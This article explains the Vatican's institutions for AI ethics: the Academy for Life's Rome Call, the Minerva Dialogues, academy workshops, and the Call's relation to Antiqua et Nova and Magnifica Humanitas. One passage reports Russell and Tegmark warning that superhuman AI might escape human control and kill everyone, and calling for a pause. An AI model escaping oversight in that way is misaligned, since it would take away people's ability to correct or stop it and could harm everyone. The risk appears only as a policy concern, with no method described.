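# The Pontifical Academy for Life and the other Vatican bodies working on artificial intelligence

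## The Academy for Life, the Rome Call and the Vatican offices around them

The Pontifical Academy for Life is a learned body under the pope that works mainly on bioethics. In February 2020 it launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles that companies, governments, universities and religious communities can sign. Six other Vatican bodies work on artificial intelligence, and in May 2026 Pope Leo XIV approved a joint commission with members from all seven. Because of how the Church's central government works, the Rome Call has a more modest standing than an official Catholic position on AI, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

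### Governing and advising

That government is the Holy See, which the pope heads. Vatican City State, the small territory in Rome where it has its seat, is legally separate. The pope governs through a set of offices called the Roman Curia. *Praedicate Evangelium* (Francis, 2022), the constitution that reorganised the Curia, provided for a Secretariat of State and sixteen dicasteries, along with courts, financial bodies and smaller offices. A dicastery is roughly a ministry. Its head, normally a prefect, reports to the pope, and no dicastery outranks another.

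Unlike an academy, a dicastery has power delegated by the pope. It acts in his name, so it can decide cases within its subject that Catholics refer to Rome. It cannot make law without his specific approval, and it must bring decisions of major importance to him. It needs clearance from the Secretariat of State before it publishes anything on relations with governments, and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith judges any draft concerning faith or morals before publication.

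A pontifical academy has no such power. Francis put the main academies among the institutions that are "not part of the Roman Curia in the strict sense", each with its own legal personality and statutes. They study questions, hold meetings and publish their findings. Their lower rank is useful because an academy can sign a statement of principles alongside Microsoft without making a rule for Catholics or a treaty.

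Four dicasteries and three academies work on AI:

- The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith safeguards Catholic teaching on faith and morals, and was one of the two authors of the Holy See's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence.
- The Dicastery for Culture and Education, the note's other author, oversees Catholic education and the Holy See's relations with the arts, sciences and technology, and has a part in the Minerva Dialogues, yearly closed meetings with technology executives.
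- The Dicastery for Communication runs the Holy See's media and studies the theological and pastoral side of communication.
- The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development deals with human rights, health, justice and peace, and above all with the economy, work, migration and the environment.
- The Academy for Life studies threats to human life and dignity, and promotes the Rome Call.
- The Pontifical Academy of Sciences is the Holy See's scientific academy and holds expert workshops on AI.
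- The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences does similar work in fields such as economics, law and sociology.

### A bioethics academy takes up AI

Pope John Paul II founded the Academy for Life in February 1994. The Holy See Press Office's *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), the statutes now in force, defines its purpose as defending and promoting the value of human life and the dignity of the person. Its three tasks are to study the problems involved across disciplines, to educate people in a "culture of life", and to inform Church leaders, medical institutions, the media and the public of its results. Nearly all the activities in the statutes concern medicine, such as following health policy, organising bioethics conferences and working with doctors and researchers of any religion or none.

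Artificial intelligence does not appear in the statutes, even though Leo XIV signed them six years after the Rome Call. The Academy's AI work therefore rests on the broader phrases, chiefly "the dignity of the person". That is a stretch from embryos and end-of-life care, though not an absurd one. The Academy came to AI partly through medicine, with a workshop on "Roboethics: Humans, Machines and Health" whose participants agreed to hold a meeting on AI the following year. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, its president from 2016 to 2025, later gave a simpler account at a signing ceremony, saying that when the Academy first proposed an ethics of algorithm design in 2020, "we immediately understood that the time was ripe" (Holy See Press Office, 2024).

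The pope appoints the president, who answers directly to him. Other offices have less control over the Academy. The Dicastery for the Laity, the Family and Life proposes one of the six councillors on its governing council, the Secretary of State approves its internal regulations, and the Academy submits its budget to the office that manages the Holy See's property. The statutes also provide for an ecclesiastical adviser to ensure that the Academy's pronouncements conform to Catholic doctrine, but the post stays vacant whenever the president or the chancellor is a cleric. The current president is an archbishop, so the Academy should have no separate adviser now.

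The statutes of 2016 and 2026 contain the same clause on whom the Academy must work with. In the English text of Francis (2016), the Academy "cooperates with the Dicasteries of the Roman Curia", and "above all" with the Secretariat of State and the Dicastery for the Laity, the Family and Life. *Praedicate Evangelium* gives two dicasteries matching duties towards the Academy. The Laity dicastery cooperates with it and "avails itself of its competence" on the protection of human life, while the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development "maintains a close relationship" with the Academy.

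These ties suit a bioethics institute but fit work on AI badly. The Academy must give priority to two offices, and neither is among the seven bodies that work on AI. Four of those seven are dicasteries, but only Integral Human Development has a specific link to the Academy. The Dicastery for Culture and Education, which is formally responsible for relations with the world of technology, has no such link. It coordinates seven other pontifical academies, including those for theology, archaeology and Latin, but not the Academy for Life. So when the Academy began courting technology companies, only the general rule about cooperation obliged it to consult the dicastery most concerned.

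### What signing the Rome Call involves

The Call dates from 28 February 2020, the last day of a congress in Rome on "human-centric" AI, and the organisers presented it to Pope Francis that day. A printed edition, *The Rome Call* (2024), lists five first signatories: Paglia for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), and Paola Pisano, then Italy's innovation minister. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020), a Fortune report on the day, also counts European Union officials among the signers, but the Call's own list includes none. In his remarks in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Speeches*, Paglia said he aimed "to build a movement that spreads" to public institutions, charities and industry.

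The text covers three areas (ethics, education and rights) and sets out six principles. In the short form on the RenAIssance Foundation's *The call*, the Call's main web page, they are:

1. Transparency: everyone must be able to understand AI systems.
2. Inclusion: the systems must not discriminate against anyone.
3. Accountability: someone must always answer for a machine's actions.
4. Impartiality: AI should neither act on existing biases nor introduce new ones.
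5. Reliability: "AI must be reliable".
6. Security and privacy: users' privacy needs protecting, and the technology itself has to be secure.

Signatories "commit to follow and comply with" these principles and to call for AI that serves every person and does not have profit, or the gradual replacement of people at work, as its sole goal. The page sets no deadline or reporting duty and gives no procedure for auditing or removing a signatory. The principles have no thresholds, and the description of the fifth adds little to its name. A company that rebuilt its design process around the Call and a company that changed nothing could both sign it in good faith, or at least without anyone being able to object.

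The Academy's case for the Call doesn't depend on enforcement. When the software company Salesforce signed in October 2025, Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor, argued that large companies have the money and expertise to "develop concrete solutions" and can build ethics in from the design stage, according to the Holy See Press Office. Father Andrea Ciucci, the Academy's secretary general, has described the Call as a method of dialogue between institutions, universities, religious communities and technology companies. Most of what has followed the signatures can fairly be called dialogue, which is much easier to achieve than compliance.

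### The Foundation, Benanti and the follow-up

The RenAIssance Foundation now helps the Academy promote the Call. Francis set up the non-profit on 12 April 2021, at Paglia's proposal, with its seat at the Academy. It describes itself as an "instrumental entity" of the Academy, meaning that it exists to carry out the Academy's work. It spreads the Call, encourages research and joint projects on AI ethics, and raises money for both. It has legal personality, so it can sign agreements in its own name.

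Its scientific director is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches moral theology and the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He is the person most closely associated with "algorethics", the Call's word for ethics in the design of algorithms. In a podcast interview, the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, he explained the spelling of the Foundation's name by saying that the Renaissance put human beings back at the centre and a "RenAIssance" would do the same in building AI, with the Call as its blueprint. He was still scientific director in August 2026, when the RenAIssance Foundation's *Paolo Benanti to join UNESCO roundtable on plural intelligences and agentic AI* (2026) announced an online discussion of AI agents with a business council of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency.

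Follow-up with the signatories has mostly meant more meetings and texts. On the first anniversary, the FAO published statements in which its director-general said the organisation was "fully committed" to the Call and used ethical AI in its work, and Microsoft recalled its pledge to honour the six principles. At a gathering in Hiroshima in July 2024, the organisers added a document on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The document treats governance of the technology as a continuing process, and IBM renewed its commitment at the event, as the Holy See Press Office (2024) reported. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024) covers the Foundation's activities from October 2022 to October 2023. Because the anniversary and Hiroshima statements are the signatories' own accounts, they show that Microsoft, IBM and the FAO stayed involved but can't establish whether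 they kept to the principles or changed any product as a result.

The total number of signatories is hard to establish, because the Call's website sorts its supporters into organisations and endorsers, and the press releases describe them by kind instead of giving a total. The release for the Salesforce signing listed companies including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm, along with the FAO, "numerous universities", individuals, and representatives of the major religions. It did not mention Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, though it gave only examples. Eight universities, from Florida to Johannesburg, signed together at a 2022 summit where 36 universities were represented, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The newest civil-society entries on the RenAIssance Foundation's site, up to January 2026, include a school in Dallas, a Shia Muslim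 association and an institute for global justice. Such different signatories are unlikely to be promising the same thing, since a chip maker can change how it designs products, while a school can mostly change what it teaches and buys.

### Partners outside the Curia

Religious leaders joined the Call in stages. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed with Paglia at the Vatican in January 2023, and Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed in 2024. The Hiroshima meeting that July brought in sixteen new signatories and representatives of eleven religions, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). In a companion release, the Holy See Press Office (2024) described the platform as now "representative of most people on the planet", which is true only if religious leaders who sign are taken to represent all their believers.

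The Academy organised the Hiroshima event with three outside bodies: Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and a commission of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. The Holy See has its own Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue, which promotes and supervises relations with non-Christian religions other than Judaism, and another dicastery handles relations with Jews. Neither was an organising partner, though they may well have helped in other ways.

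The Foundation has done the same with peace research through a three-year agreement with the University for Peace, which the UN General Assembly established in 1980. The agreement took effect in February 2026. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026) describes plans for joint teaching, seminars, publications and exchanges of researchers. Later addenda are to set out the details of each programme. Ciucci also announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and interreligious dialogue.

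The Academy, the university's Rome centre and the Pontifical Lateran University then organised AI4Peace 2026, a conference in Rome planned for 20 to 22 September. INSEIT's *Official Call for Papers AI4Peace* (2026) invited research in thirteen areas on how AI might help prevent conflict and protect human rights. At least two experts were to review each full-length paper without knowing who had written it. The conference thus asks participants for findings that others can criticise, unlike a signing ceremony. Authors did have to agree in advance that their work would align with the organisers' core values, including human dignity.

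### From Paglia to Pegoraro

Leo XIV appointed Pegoraro to succeed Paglia on 27 May 2025. The Academy's AI work continued with little visible change. Qualcomm signed the Call seventeen days later and Salesforce in the autumn, Benanti remained scientific director, and the agreements on peace followed in 2026. On 16 November 2026 the Academy signed a further agreement on AI ethics with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, its partner at Hiroshima, according to the RenAIssance Foundation. The work may be shifting slightly towards universities and research, but Paglia had already begun working with universities and other religions, so it is hard to credit Pegoraro with the change.

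The new statutes of February 2026 did not redirect the work either. The Catholic news site Aleteia (2026) judged their main innovation to be a category of "supporters", who assist the Academy without being members and whose appointment the Secretariat of State must clear. The disputes it recalled from the Paglia years were about whether the Academy had broken with John Paul II's legacy in bioethics.

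Leo XIV has kept up the papal attention too. On 30 October 2026 he received participants in a meeting the Academy had promoted, and Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reported his advice to AI scientists. Bioethics is still the Academy's main business, though. The members chose access to health care as the subject of their yearly assembly in February 2026. Leo XIV's *Discorso del santo padre Leone XIV ai partecipanti all'assemblea plenaria* (2026), given that month, was his first address to them with Pegoraro as their president.

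## Three ways of meeting scientists and technology companies

When a company signs the Rome Call, the Academy for Life learns what that company will promise in public, but much less about how the technology works, how fast it is improving, or what worries the people building it. To learn those things, Church officials have to talk to scientists and executives, which they do mainly at the Academy of Sciences' workshops, the Minerva Dialogues and the Academy for Life's own conferences. Participants take on no obligations by attending. The three channels differ in who attends and in how much outsiders can find out afterwards.

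| | Academy of Sciences' workshops | Minerva Dialogues | Academy for Life's meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual guests | Scientists and scholars | Senior technology executives, Church officials, theologians, philosophers | Doctors, ethicists and theologians; AI scientists in October 2026 |
| Public? | Largely, through published proceedings | No | Partly, through press briefings and statements |
| What comes out | Papers, sometimes a book | Contacts and better-informed officials | Papal messages, statements and, in 2020, the Rome Call |
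| Anyone bound? | No | No | No, though the Call's signatories make a voluntary pledge |

### The Academy of Sciences' workshops

The Academy of Sciences took up AI early. Bishop Paul Tighe, a Curia official, recalled in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2022), an interview with the American ethicist Brian Green, that the Academy's scientific members had encouraged Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo, then its chancellor, to address the subject. The Academy held a meeting on big data in scientific research in November 2015, followed by "Power and Limitations of Artificial Intelligence" in late 2016 and "Robotics, AI, and Humanity" in May 2019. The physicist Stephen Hawking attended some of these discussions.

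The Academy posts its conference proceedings online, and in March 2021 it launched a book with the same title as the 2019 workshop. Publication is the great advantage of working this way, because anyone who thinks a speaker got something wrong can look up the claim, see who made it and answer it. A good paper may change a reader's mind, but no Curia office has to act on it, and the Academy itself can't do much with a finding once it is in print. Tighe called the Academy "more of a consultative body" that tends not to take on executive functions.

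By 2024, speakers at the Academy's headquarters were asking whether companies should build the most capable AI systems. At a two-day conference on technology and human flourishing that May, Keyun Ruan, chief information security officer at Google's parent company Alphabet, asked why anyone needs artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. McLellan (2024) reported in *Tech leaders discuss AI and well-being at Vatican conference* that Ruan said investment in AGI was not matched by investment in ethics or in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Philip Larrey, a priest and philosopher who chairs the non-profit Humanity 2.0, proposed human flourishing as the test of whether people are using AI correctly. The economist Dennis Snower blamed the focus on profit and shareholder value. Janet Adams of SingularityNET,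 a marketplace for AI algorithms, was much more hopeful about AGI but also asked who would develop it and with what values.

Several speakers took flourishing as the goal, which is easy to agree on, but McLellan mentions no joint recommendations. Cardinal Peter Turkson, the Academy's current chancellor, addressed the conference, but McLellan names no speaker from the Academy for Life.

At a forum in the same building that October, Max Tegmark made a more definite proposal. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He wanted the Church to call for a pause on AGI and superintelligence until someone worked out how to control them, McLellan reported. According to Catholic News Service, he cited the precedent of human cloning, which the Church opposed and countries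 outlawed even though it could have made a great deal of money. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because no large industry depended on human cloning when governments banned it, whereas AI developers in 2024 already had paying customers and enormous investments to protect.

An AI meeting at Casina Pio IV, the villa in the Vatican Gardens where the Academy of Sciences has its seat, may be run by another organisation. In October 2025 fifty experts came there for "Digital Rerum Novarum", a conference that the Academy of Social Sciences ran with an American law school, according to Notre Dame Law School's *Notre Dame Faculty Contribute to Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*. Arc reported that Cory Labrecque, a bioethicist and member of the Academy for Life, spoke at an October seminar, apparently this one, so the academies do draw on some of the same people. In September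 2026 the International Center for Consciousness Studies held a discussion of AI and creativity at the villa, according to Zazoom's *IA gli esperti in Vaticano* (2026).

AI was also among the subjects of the Academy of Sciences' plenary assembly in September 2024, which Tridente (2024) described in *The future of the planet and the challenges of artificial intelligence*. Two years later the plenary's theme was the future of science. In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (Leo XIV, 2026), the pope spoke about AI's promise for medicine and its use in surveillance and weapons, but when he discussed the Academy's own activities, he praised its summits on climate resilience. AI seems to be one of the Academy's several interests, and probably not the largest at present.

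### The Minerva Dialogues

The Minerva Dialogues began in 2016, when a group of Silicon Valley executives at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area asked Éric Salobir, a French Dominican priest, how they could contact the Vatican. One of them was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI. They wanted to involve religious traditions in general, but the Catholic Church was convenient because it had a headquarters, according to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work*. "They wanted to alert us to something that was coming," Tighe remembered. The first meeting took place that year in a Dominican library in Rome, beside the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva, after which the talks were named.

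Elias Wachtel, in an April 2026 report in The Atlantic, instead describes the Vatican as taking the initiative and inviting prominent technologists to discuss ethics. Both accounts can be true if the executives asked for a meeting and officials then sent the invitations. The order matters a little because people worried about corporate influence will care that the companies' side approached first.

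Salobir was well placed to make the introduction. He led a network of priests and technologists that Heilweil (2019) profiled in *Deliver Us From A.I.?*, and later became president of the Human Technology Foundation, which connects companies, researchers and others with a stake in technology. Tighe credits him with being able to "walk in both worlds".

The talks have continued in private every year. Participants have included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as well as senior Vatican officials, theologians and philosophers. Tighe told Green that the early Church participants came from the Vatican's justice and communications offices and from Rome's pontifical universities. He did not mention the Academy for Life among them.

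Tighe became the main go-between, mostly, he says, because English is his first language. He had come to Rome from Dublin in 2007 to work in communications and had helped set up the pope's Twitter account. Since 2022 he has been secretary, the second-ranking official, of the Dicastery for Culture and Education. His post is the Dialogues' clearest link with the dicastery, though partly by chance, since he attended the first meeting while working for a different office. Others also link the two, including Green, his interviewer, who belongs to the dicastery's research group on AI and has attended the Dialogues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* (2026).

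Pope Francis encouraged these contacts from about 2018, when he told Tighe that visiting business people had urged the Church to think about AI more deliberately. In 2023 he publicly approved of the Dialogues, whose contents stayed private. He received the participants, said he greatly valued the exchange, and hoped for "a serious and inclusive global discussion" on using the technology responsibly, The Irish Times reported.

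These meetings gave Vatican officials an early warning about the pace of AI. They were hearing from senior people in the industry six years before the release of ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. The officials could also consider what they heard in light of their own concerns. At a session on medical diagnosis and personalised treatment, Tighe realised that the same tools would widen the gap between patients if health systems stayed unequal.

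### Objections to closed meetings

A yearly private conversation between a religious authority and some of the world's richest companies is open to obvious objections. Outsiders can't check what the executives claimed, or whether officials came to accept the industry's view of what is possible and what is inevitable. The executives gain some respectability from the setting and from meeting the pope, without having to defend anything in public. The discussion is also hard to call inclusive, because the people who will live with the results, such as workers who lose their jobs or patients in poor countries, take part only if somebody invites them.

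Tighe's remarks to Green suggest a possible reply. He compared the debate between science and faith to diplomacy, in which the two sides start with points they share and build enough trust to raise "the more difficult issues" later. He also worried about journalists' instinct to write that the Church condemns something. An executive who expects that headline will probably bring a prepared speech, but one who trusts the others present may admit that the company doesn't understand its own product very well.

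This defence was stronger in 2016 than it is in 2026. After ten years the participants should have reached the difficult issues, and nobody outside can tell whether they have. The Vatican has also shown that it can talk to AI companies publicly. It invited Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, to speak at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope's encyclical on AI, in May 2026. A senior Vatican source told the National Catholic Reporter that the invitation expressed a desire to participate more fully in such dialogues.

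The fear that companies have captured the Church's thinking has less support. The encyclical calls for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good instead of profit, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). One would not expect this from an institution the industry had won over, though nobody knows what the text would have said without the Dialogues. Publishing a list of participants and a short, unattributed summary after each meeting would address much of the complaint about secrecy without making discussion much less frank.

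### Microsoft's two contacts

Microsoft has dealt with two sets of Church officials, one through the Academy for Life and the other through the Minerva Dialogues. Its president, Brad Smith, signed the Academy's Rome Call in 2020, and its chief technology officer, Scott, attended the Dialogues.

The Academy for Life got a public commitment. A customer, an employee or a journalist can compare a Microsoft product with the six principles and ask the company to explain any difference. But Smith's signature gave the Academy no information about which systems Microsoft was building or how well its engineers could control them.

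Scott could have supplied that. Under the Call's transparency principle, everyone must be able to understand AI systems. In a private session, officials could have asked him whether Microsoft's engineers understand their own models, and followed up if the answer was vague. The weakness of this arrangement is that there is no public record of such an exchange. If Scott had said that large models could not meet the principle, the officials in the room would have learned something important about the Call, but they could not easily have quoted him, and the Academy for Life might never have heard about it.

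A workshop at the Academy of Sciences could have served a third purpose by putting the same claim to independent scientists and publishing their replies. A company has less reason to be candid there, but its claims must withstand criticism. None of these routes could establish whether Microsoft complied with the Call. That would require someone with access to the company's systems and the authority to report on them.

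### The meeting of 30 October 2026

Until recently the Academy for Life's own conferences stayed fairly close to its usual subjects. One in February 2024 was about what it means to be human, and its press briefing included the physicist Jim Al-Khalili and the economist Mariana Mazzucato, a member of the Academy, according to Catholic News World's *Vatican Hosts Conference on Humans and Technology + Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In November 2025 the Academy held a three-day congress on AI and medicine with an international federation of Catholic medical associations. Speakers warned against reducing patient care to data, according to Digital Watch's *Vatican gathers global experts on AI and medicine*.

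The meeting of 30 October 2026 was about AI in general and whether people can keep control of it. The Academy organised it with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, and members of the Vatican's new joint commission on AI attended. The speakers included Tegmark and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who took part, describes the talks as "a small private meeting" before the group's audience with the pope. But the Academy released statements from the speakers, and Marcus published his own remarks the next day, so outsiders know far more about this meeting than about a typical session of the Minerva Dialogues.

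Russell said that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines while admitting a good chance that success would kill everyone. He wanted them to build systems "guaranteed to remain under control" instead, as Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reported. Tegmark asked the Vatican for moral leadership and made recommendations for the joint commission. Another speaker, Valérie Pisano, objected to treating the present path as inevitable. Marcus endorsed many of Tegmark's recommendations and agreed with Russell that the industry's current path is untenable. Cardinal Michael Czerny, speaking for the commission, asked people to move from words and ideas to "concrete actions", according to Zazoom's *IA dal Vaticano l’appello a regole e responsabilità umane* (2026).

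These speakers were mostly on one side of the argument. Neither Catholic Culture nor Marcus names a current executive of a leading AI developer among them, so the meeting was almost the reverse of the Minerva Dialogues, where developers do much of the talking. Officials who attended both would have heard a wider range of opinion than at either alone, but the two sides would not have had to answer each other.

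Leo XIV made five points in his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026):

1. AI's future is not fixed, and people are responsible for guiding, changing or sometimes rejecting its uses.
2. Machines are tools, and giving them rights or legal personhood could hide the humans responsible for harm.
3. Decisions about life, liberty and the use of force need effective human oversight. The pope encouraged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.
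4. AI should serve the common good, with its benefits going especially to those most in need.
5. Many of the ethical principles are already known, but the institutions to put them into practice are missing, above all international ones.

None of the five contains a call for the pause that Tegmark had urged on the Church two years earlier. The first comes closest, because in it the pope added that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control.

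The fifth point, which the pope called perhaps the most urgent, is awkward for the hosts. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. The Academy for Life's best-known work on AI, the Rome Call, is a statement of principles and provides none of these. He was talking about international institutions, however, and did not criticise the Call. A charitable reading is that the Call helped to settle the principles and that the next step is up to governments. But collecting more signatures on the same text would do little to solve this problem.

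The Academy of Sciences could plausibly have held this meeting itself, since the talks took place in its building and Tegmark had made a similar appeal there in 2024. How capable AI may become, and whether anyone can control it, are questions for scientists before bioethicists. But the Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute are the only organisers named in accounts of the meeting, and nothing in them suggests that anyone took the work away from the Academy of Sciences. The Academy of Sciences' usual kind of workshop would have aimed at published papers, and ideally would have included scientists who disagree with Russell and Tegmark. The Academy for Life instead worked with a campaigning organisation and put its proposals before officials who might act on them, which is closer to how it has promoted the Rome Call.

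## How the Academy's work relates to official teaching

The Academy for Life's work on AI is not official Catholic teaching. The fullest official statements are *Antiqua et Nova*, the doctrinal note of January 2025, and *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical of May 2026, and the Academy issued neither. Both agree with much of the Rome Call, but none of their 439 footnotes cites it. *Antiqua et Nova* does quote a speech that Pope Francis addressed to the Academy's members on the day the Call was launched.

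### A promise, a note and an encyclical

The Rome Call asks its signatories to keep a promise they chose to make. Nobody else owes it anything, Catholics included.

*Antiqua et Nova* is addressed mainly to people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and calls on them to give AI careful attention, though the Holy See hopes others will read it too. The note has its standing because the pope approved it. Under *Donum Veritatis*, a 1990 instruction, documents that the Church's doctrine office publishes with the pope's express approval share in his ordinary teaching authority. But the note is the work of two dicasteries and ranks below what a pope teaches in his own name.

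An encyclical is one of the most authoritative forms of that personal teaching. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) asks Catholics, other Christians and everyone of goodwill to work together for the common good. He also appeals specifically to AI developers to be transparent and to take responsibility for the communities their work affects. The Call is meant for largely the same people, but Leo doesn't ask them to sign anything.

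Canon law expects Catholics to receive a pope's teaching on faith and morals with "religious submission of the intellect and will", even when he is not defining a dogma. That doesn't make every sentence of an encyclical binding. A Catholic can think Leo XIV overestimates how much water AI systems use, for example, without dissenting from the faith. Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and he repeats Francis's view that the Church has no definitive opinion on many specific questions.

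Microsoft signed the Call in 2020, and its promise covers the work of all its engineers, whether Catholic or atheist. Only the Catholic engineers have a religious duty to heed the note and the encyclical, and they would have the same duty at a company that had not signed the Call.

### How *Antiqua et Nova* came about

The dicasteries responsible for doctrine and for culture and education issued the note together. The two prefects, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it with two secretaries, Monsignor Armando Matteo for doctrine and Bishop Paul Tighe for culture. Francis approved the text and ordered its publication at an audience with them on 14 January 2025. It came out on 28 January, the feast of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas.

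The Academy for Life is not among the issuers, as expected, since an academy has no power to issue doctrine. We can't tell from the signature page whether the drafters consulted it.

*Antiqua et Nova* begins its 117-paragraph argument with human intelligence, holding that people think as whole persons, with bodies, relationships and a desire for truth. The dicasteries accept that AI can perform tasks, sometimes better than people can, but say it lacks "the ability to think". They therefore call it a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. They also argue that only a person can be morally responsible for what an AI system does, because only a person has a conscience and acts freely.

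No advance in AI could refute the first step, because the dicasteries hold that even a system that appeared truly intelligent would only be carrying out functions. Readers who believe that good enough reasoning is thinking will reject this view, but they can still accept the conclusion about responsibility, since a court can make a doctor or a company, but not a program, pay for harm.

### What the footnotes cite

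The Holy See Press Office's edition of *Antiqua et Nova* has 215 footnotes, and *Magnifica Humanitas* has 224. The table shows how many in each cite the Call, the Church's meetings with scientists and executives, or related work.

| Source cited | *Antiqua et Nova* | *Magnifica Humanitas* |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Call | 0 | 0 |
| Francis's address to the Academy for Life, February 2020 | 4 | 0 |
| Francis's address to the Academy of Sciences, September 2024 | 1 | 0 |
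| Francis's address to the Minerva Dialogues, March 2023 | 7 | 1 |
| *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, 2024 | 2 | 0 |
| *Antiqua et Nova* | – | 7 |

The main text of *Antiqua et Nova* does not name the Call, either academy or the Dialogues.

The four citations of the address to the Academy for Life support fairly general points. Footnote 2 cites it for Francis's description of the present age as one of "epochal change", but also cites a speech he had made to the Curia two months earlier, so the idea probably did not originate with the Academy. The other three citations concern human rights as common ground, the power of technology to shape people's values, and the danger of sacrificing dignity to efficiency. The single citation of the address to the Academy of Sciences supports the remark that people can use AI for good or ill.

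The dicasteries draw more on the Minerva address in the note. They take from it their main test for any new technology, which is whether it respects the dignity of every man and woman. They also use it on inequality, medical decisions and "social scoring", the practice of rating people by their past behaviour. On scoring, they quote Francis's warning against algorithms that exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness and "the hope that people are able to change". Leo XIV quotes the same words in the encyclical when he discusses automated decisions about jobs, credit and public services. Francis first gave this warning to a meeting of technology executives and Church officials, and it is now part of official teaching at two levels, the note and the encyclical.

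This may simply be because the drafters knew the speech to the 2023 Dialogues meeting best, so it doesn't mean that the Dialogues influenced the note nearly twice as much as the Academy for Life did. The encyclical's footnote describes that meeting as promoted by the Dicastery for Culture and Education, which went on to co-write *Antiqua et Nova*, and Tighe, the Church's main contact for the Dialogues, signed the note.

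Unlike the papal speeches the dicasteries cite, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* is a work of research. The book is by the AI Research Group of the Dicastery for Culture and Education's Centre for Digital Culture, to which the ethicist Brian Green belongs. The dicasteries recommend it in footnote 14 on the theology of human nature and in footnote 98 on ethics, citing about two hundred pages in all. They offer it as further reading, not as an authority, but they don't recommend any publication of the Academy for Life even as further reading.

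### What a citation can show

A citation shows that the drafters knew a text and found it useful, but not where the idea came from. If somebody at the Academy suggested lines for Francis's 2020 speech, the Academy had more influence on the note than four footnotes imply. If the pope and his staff wrote the whole speech, the Academy may have contributed little beyond the occasion for it.

The missing citations are also hard to interpret. Doctrinal texts mostly cite scripture, councils and popes, so the drafters might have left out the Call by convention. But *Antiqua et Nova* also cites a UNESCO guide on generative AI, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body, and the computing pioneer Alan Turing, so a statement of principles from a pontifical academy would hardly have looked out of place. Perhaps the dicasteries didn't want a doctrinal text to seem to vouch for the companies that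 had signed the Call, though that is a guess.

One hint that the Call had some influence without being named is footnote 94, which quotes Francis telling the Minerva participants that agreement was growing on "inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability". If equity corresponds to impartiality, these are the Call's principles except accountability, which the dicasteries mention in the sentence the footnote supports. Francis may have had the Call in mind, but the resemblance isn't proof, because he presented the list as a growing consensus and the same words appear in many statements on AI ethics.

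### The six principles in a hospital

*Antiqua et Nova* contains some counterpart to each principle in the Rome Call for AI Ethics, usually with more detail.

| Rome Call | *Antiqua et Nova* |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Algorithms that help people decide should be transparent, although deep neural networks make results hard to explain |
| Inclusion | AI-based medicine may favour richer patients, who already have better care |
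| Accountability | Human decision-makers have ultimate responsibility, with accountability at each stage |
| Impartiality | Errors in medical tools can multiply into wider social inequality |
| Reliability | Algorithms should be robust enough to handle inconsistencies |
| Security and privacy | Algorithms should be secure, and privacy protects a person's inner life and freedom |

The two texts agree that someone must answer for the death, but they differ on whether the program should have been making the decision at all. The program would have met all six principles if doctors and patients could understand it, it was secure and generally reliable, it treated every group fairly, and the manufacturer had agreed to answer for its mistakes. On a literal reading of the principles, the hospital would then have done nothing wrong by letting it choose. In the note, the Holy See rules this out because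 decisions about treatment must stay with a person and "should never be delegated to AI".

The dicasteries add two limits. A hospital may not choose patients mainly by cost or efficiency, however accurate the calculation, and it may not let a machine replace the relationship between patients and their caregivers. Both limits follow from the note's account of the person, which the six principles don't contain. The Call as a whole does ask for AI that serves every person, so a conscientious signatory might reach similar conclusions, though the Call doesn't spell them out.

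The note also does not explain how to divide the blame when something goes wrong with an AI system. The dicasteries assign responsibility first to those who develop and manage such systems and then to those who use them. A doctor who approved every AI recommendation after a two-second glance would technically have kept the decision in human hands. The dicasteries warn against depending too heavily on AI, but they propose no way for a hospital to check whether its doctors are exercising judgement or approving recommendations automatically.

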